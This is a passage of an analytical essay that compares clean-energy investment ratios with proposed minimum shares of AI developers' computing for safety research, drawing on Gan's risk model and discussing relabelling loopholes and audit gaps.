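Without clean investment, fossil fuels would probably have met much of the demand that clean electricity covered, and emissions would be higher. But carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so even steady emissions make the problem worse every year.

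Some effective altruists would judge neglect by results instead of spending, and count climate change as neglected until emissions flatten. Emissions have now flattened, so climate change would no longer count as neglected, even though the world is heading for 2.5°C of warming. A stricter test, such as whether emissions are falling fast enough to meet a temperature goal, would avoid this problem.

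Donors still can't use a results test to decide where to give. If emissions stay high after trillions of dollars of spending, the easy opportunities may be gone, which would be a reason to give elsewhere. Results are more useful to governments, which are responsible for whether emissions fall.

### Proposed shares for AI safety

According to Gan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The earlier estimates put frontier developers' spending on research computing and capabilities researchers at about $51 billion in 2026. A third of that is about $17 billion, roughly 18 times the central estimate of what those developers spend on safety.

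A rapid increase to $17 billion might achieve little, because the field could responsibly use only about $2.3 billion in 2028, according to the earlier estimate based on Chuzeville's model. A company that had to spend far more than its safety researchers could use would have a strong reason to define safety more broadly.

Anthropic has published a rough estimate, based on best-effort labels, that safety used about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026. If all four frontier developers matched that share, their safety computing would cost about $2.8 billion a year instead of the $720 million in the central estimate. Total safety spending would be about $4.3 billion, and its ratio to developers' total spending would be about 1:49 instead of 1:94. However, Anthropic's figure is weak evidence about all four developers because it covers only one week at one company.

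The best-known promise of this kind is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give a safety team 20% of the computing it had secured by that date, spread over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year. The pledge also excluded computing acquired later, so the promised share of OpenAI's total would shrink as its supply grew. For example, a company that has 100 units of computing and doubles its supply every year will have 1,600 units after four years, and the 20 units it promised would then be 1.25% of its supply.

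A legal minimum could avoid this problem by applying to current computing. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI systems above a given level of capability. The proposals include minimum shares of computing for customers and for transparent safety research, limits on which models companies can use for research, and a monthly ceiling on risk.

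Setting minimum shares of computing for both customers and safety also limits capabilities research. If customers must receive 45% and safety 15%, at most 40% remains for making models more capable. With a minimum for safety alone, a developer could take all the extra computing for safety from customers and leave its capabilities research unchanged.

### Taking computing from customers or research

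Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks which of those two sources should supply the extra safety computing. In his model, a developer initially uses 50% of its computing for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. A regulator tries to minimise the chance that people lose control of AI, while limiting the loss of service to customers and the delay to progress.

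The monthly risk of catastrophe is

> λ = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk from each month of running a model at the current level of capability, and k is the risk from each further step in capability. S is safety knowledge, which reduces both. Slower progress leaves the total risk from the steps unchanged, but each level lasts longer, so the total risk from h grows. Slower progress also gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous models arrive.

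When safety research gets 5% of computing, it removes about 8% of the remaining monthly risk each month. Half of this reduction would continue without dedicated computing, for example from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing, so raising the share from 5% to 14.8% speeds up the reduction by only 36%.

The starting risk of 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan treats as a scenario rather than an estimate. He sets the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. He also assumes that available computing power doubles every six months. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), uses the same scenario.

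In the main comparison, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The policies marked "customers pay" take all the extra safety computing from customers. The one marked "research pays" takes it all from capabilities research, in a version of the model that caps customers at 45% of computing even after the 18 months.

| Policy | Safety (%) | Capabilities research (%) | Customers (%) | Safety-to-research ratio | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
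|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 50 | 45 | 1:10 | 75.0 |
| Constant share, customers pay | 14.8 | 50 | 35.2 | 1:3.4 | 57.7 |
| High share first, customers pay | 25.8, then 5 | 50 | 24.2, then 45 | 1:1.9, then 1:10 | 52.1 |
| Constant share, research pays | 14.3 | 40.7 | 45 | 1:2.8 | 54.8 |

A twelve-stage policy that starts with more than a third of computing devoted to safety and gradually lowers the share to 5% cuts the risk to 51%. Early safety work takes less away from customers, because the developer then has less computing and weaker models to offer them. It also reduces risk for the rest of the period.

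This makes a ratio difficult to use as a target. The two-stage policy, third in the table, beats a constant share, yet its ratio returns to 1:10 after about 12 months, before most of the danger arrives. An auditor who checked the ratio near the end would see no improvement. A regulator could instead set a total for the whole period or a schedule that falls over time.

The probabilities depend on judgements nobody can verify. If the starting risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. In a version where it continues at full strength, Gan's chosen constant-share policy leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The model covers only one developer and represents its rivals by a 12-month limit on delay. For these reasons, the model is better evidence about how the policies compare than about how much risk any of them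 would leave.

### Raising the numerator or cutting the denominator

Either side of a ratio can change to meet a target. Starting from BloombergNEF's 2025 totals, the world could reach 4:1 by raising clean supply investment from $1.29 trillion to $4.76 trillion, or by cutting fossil investment from $1.19 trillion to about $320 billion. The second route adds no clean energy, and fuel would become scarce and expensive if demand didn't fall too.

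A country can also keep its denominator small by importing fuel, because drilling abroad doesn't count as domestic investment. South Korea invested 11 cents in local clean supply for every dollar it spent on imported fossil fuels. BloombergNEF's investment ratio excludes spending on those imports, and the firm says Asia Pacific needs a ratio above the global 4:1.

For AI, cutting capabilities spending has a clearer advantage, because it doesn't require safety researchers to absorb more money than they can use. Reaching a 1:2 ratio would take either about $25 billion of safety spending, with capabilities research at its current $51 billion, or a cut in capabilities research to about $4.5 billion, with safety spending unchanged. The cut would sharply slow AI development, along with any useful products and safety tools that come from it.

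Gan's model shows when slowing research is worth the delay to customers. Starting from the constant share of 14.8%, an extra unit of safety computing reduces risk 25% more if it comes from research than if it comes from customers, because slower research gives safety researchers more time. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing that research will no longer need when the 18 months end.

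If customers can use all of that computing, the extra share should come from them now, because they lose more per unit of risk removed when it comes from research. If they can use none of it, the share should come from research. The dividing line is a customer share of 63.5% after the 18 months. The answer also changes if safety research is only a tenth as effective as assumed. Taking computing from customers then reduces risk more, because slower research mostly prolongs exposure to dangerous models.

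Gan also finds that if research already takes more than about 64% of computing, extra computing for safety should come from research, regardless of what customers can use later. He notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that its extra safety computing should come from research. That 73% includes free users, and subtracting the most they could have cost leaves 66%, which still includes safety work and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic is therefore close enough to the 64% threshold that better accounts could reverse the conclusion.

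Researchers at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, propose a different way to slow risky research. Policymakers would identify the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks. A company that crossed a set threshold would then have incentives to move resources either to safety and society's resilience, or to serving customers and building new applications.

If developers shifted computing from research to serving customers, the ratio of safety spending to research spending would rise. The ratio of safety spending to developers' total spending would stay at 1:94, because the total includes both uses. Developers who slowed research on the most powerful models in this way would get no closer to a target based on total spending. The central estimate uses total spending because customers fund future research, but a regulator who wants to slow that research should measure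 research spending separately.

Delaying a product can reduce risk without much effect on either side of the ratio. Anthropic says it has delayed releases and limited early access to models so that safety measures could keep pace. Such steps would do little to help a company meet a spending target.

### Meeting a target by relabelling

Suppose a developer uses 50 units of computing for capabilities research and 5 for safety, and a new law requires a safety-to-capabilities ratio of 1:2. Meeting it with new safety work would take another 20 units. Or the developer could relabel about 13 of its 50 capabilities units as safety without changing the work they are used for, leaving roughly 18 units against 37. Relabelling takes fewer units because each one both raises the safety total and lowers the capabilities total.

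Much of the work would be easy to relabel. For example, a company could justify counting training a chatbot to follow instructions as either safety or capabilities work. The call for a third of budgets to go to safety and "ethical use" is even more open to interpretation.

Some research advances both safety and capabilities. Gan tests what happens when a regulator fixes a constant share of spending for safety without knowing whether safety work also speeds up capabilities. At the main budget, the chance of catastrophe can be up to 5.9 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known. Where safety work doesn't speed up capabilities, not knowing how effective it is raises the chance by at most 0.15 points. In Gan's model, a regulator therefore gains more from learning which safety projects also speed up capabilities than from learning how productive safety research is.

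Counting published papers can't settle such questions, and a company could meet a target based on papers by keeping more of its capabilities research secret. Paper counts can also make safety's share look too small. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of other science, which adds to its count of non-safety work.

Banks face a similar temptation with green bonds, which companies sell to pay for environmental projects. RBC's method limits this by dividing a company's financing according to its sources of revenue, regardless of the bond's label. If a company earns 90% of its revenue from gas and 10% from wind, 90% of its green bond counts as high-carbon finance. But an oil company's first wind farm earns nothing until it opens, so money raised to build it would count mostly as fossil finance.

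AI has no comparable rule, because a research team earns no revenue that could show what its work is for. An auditor would need records of what each project used its computing for, and Anthropic's one-week estimate suggests that developers don't yet keep such records reliably. Six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to have independent auditors check their safety controls, but the accord sets no minimum share of computing for safety that those auditors could check.

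Even accurate records would show only how the computing was allocated. Gan defines safety knowledge by how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe, which counts of papers, tests or chips don't measure.
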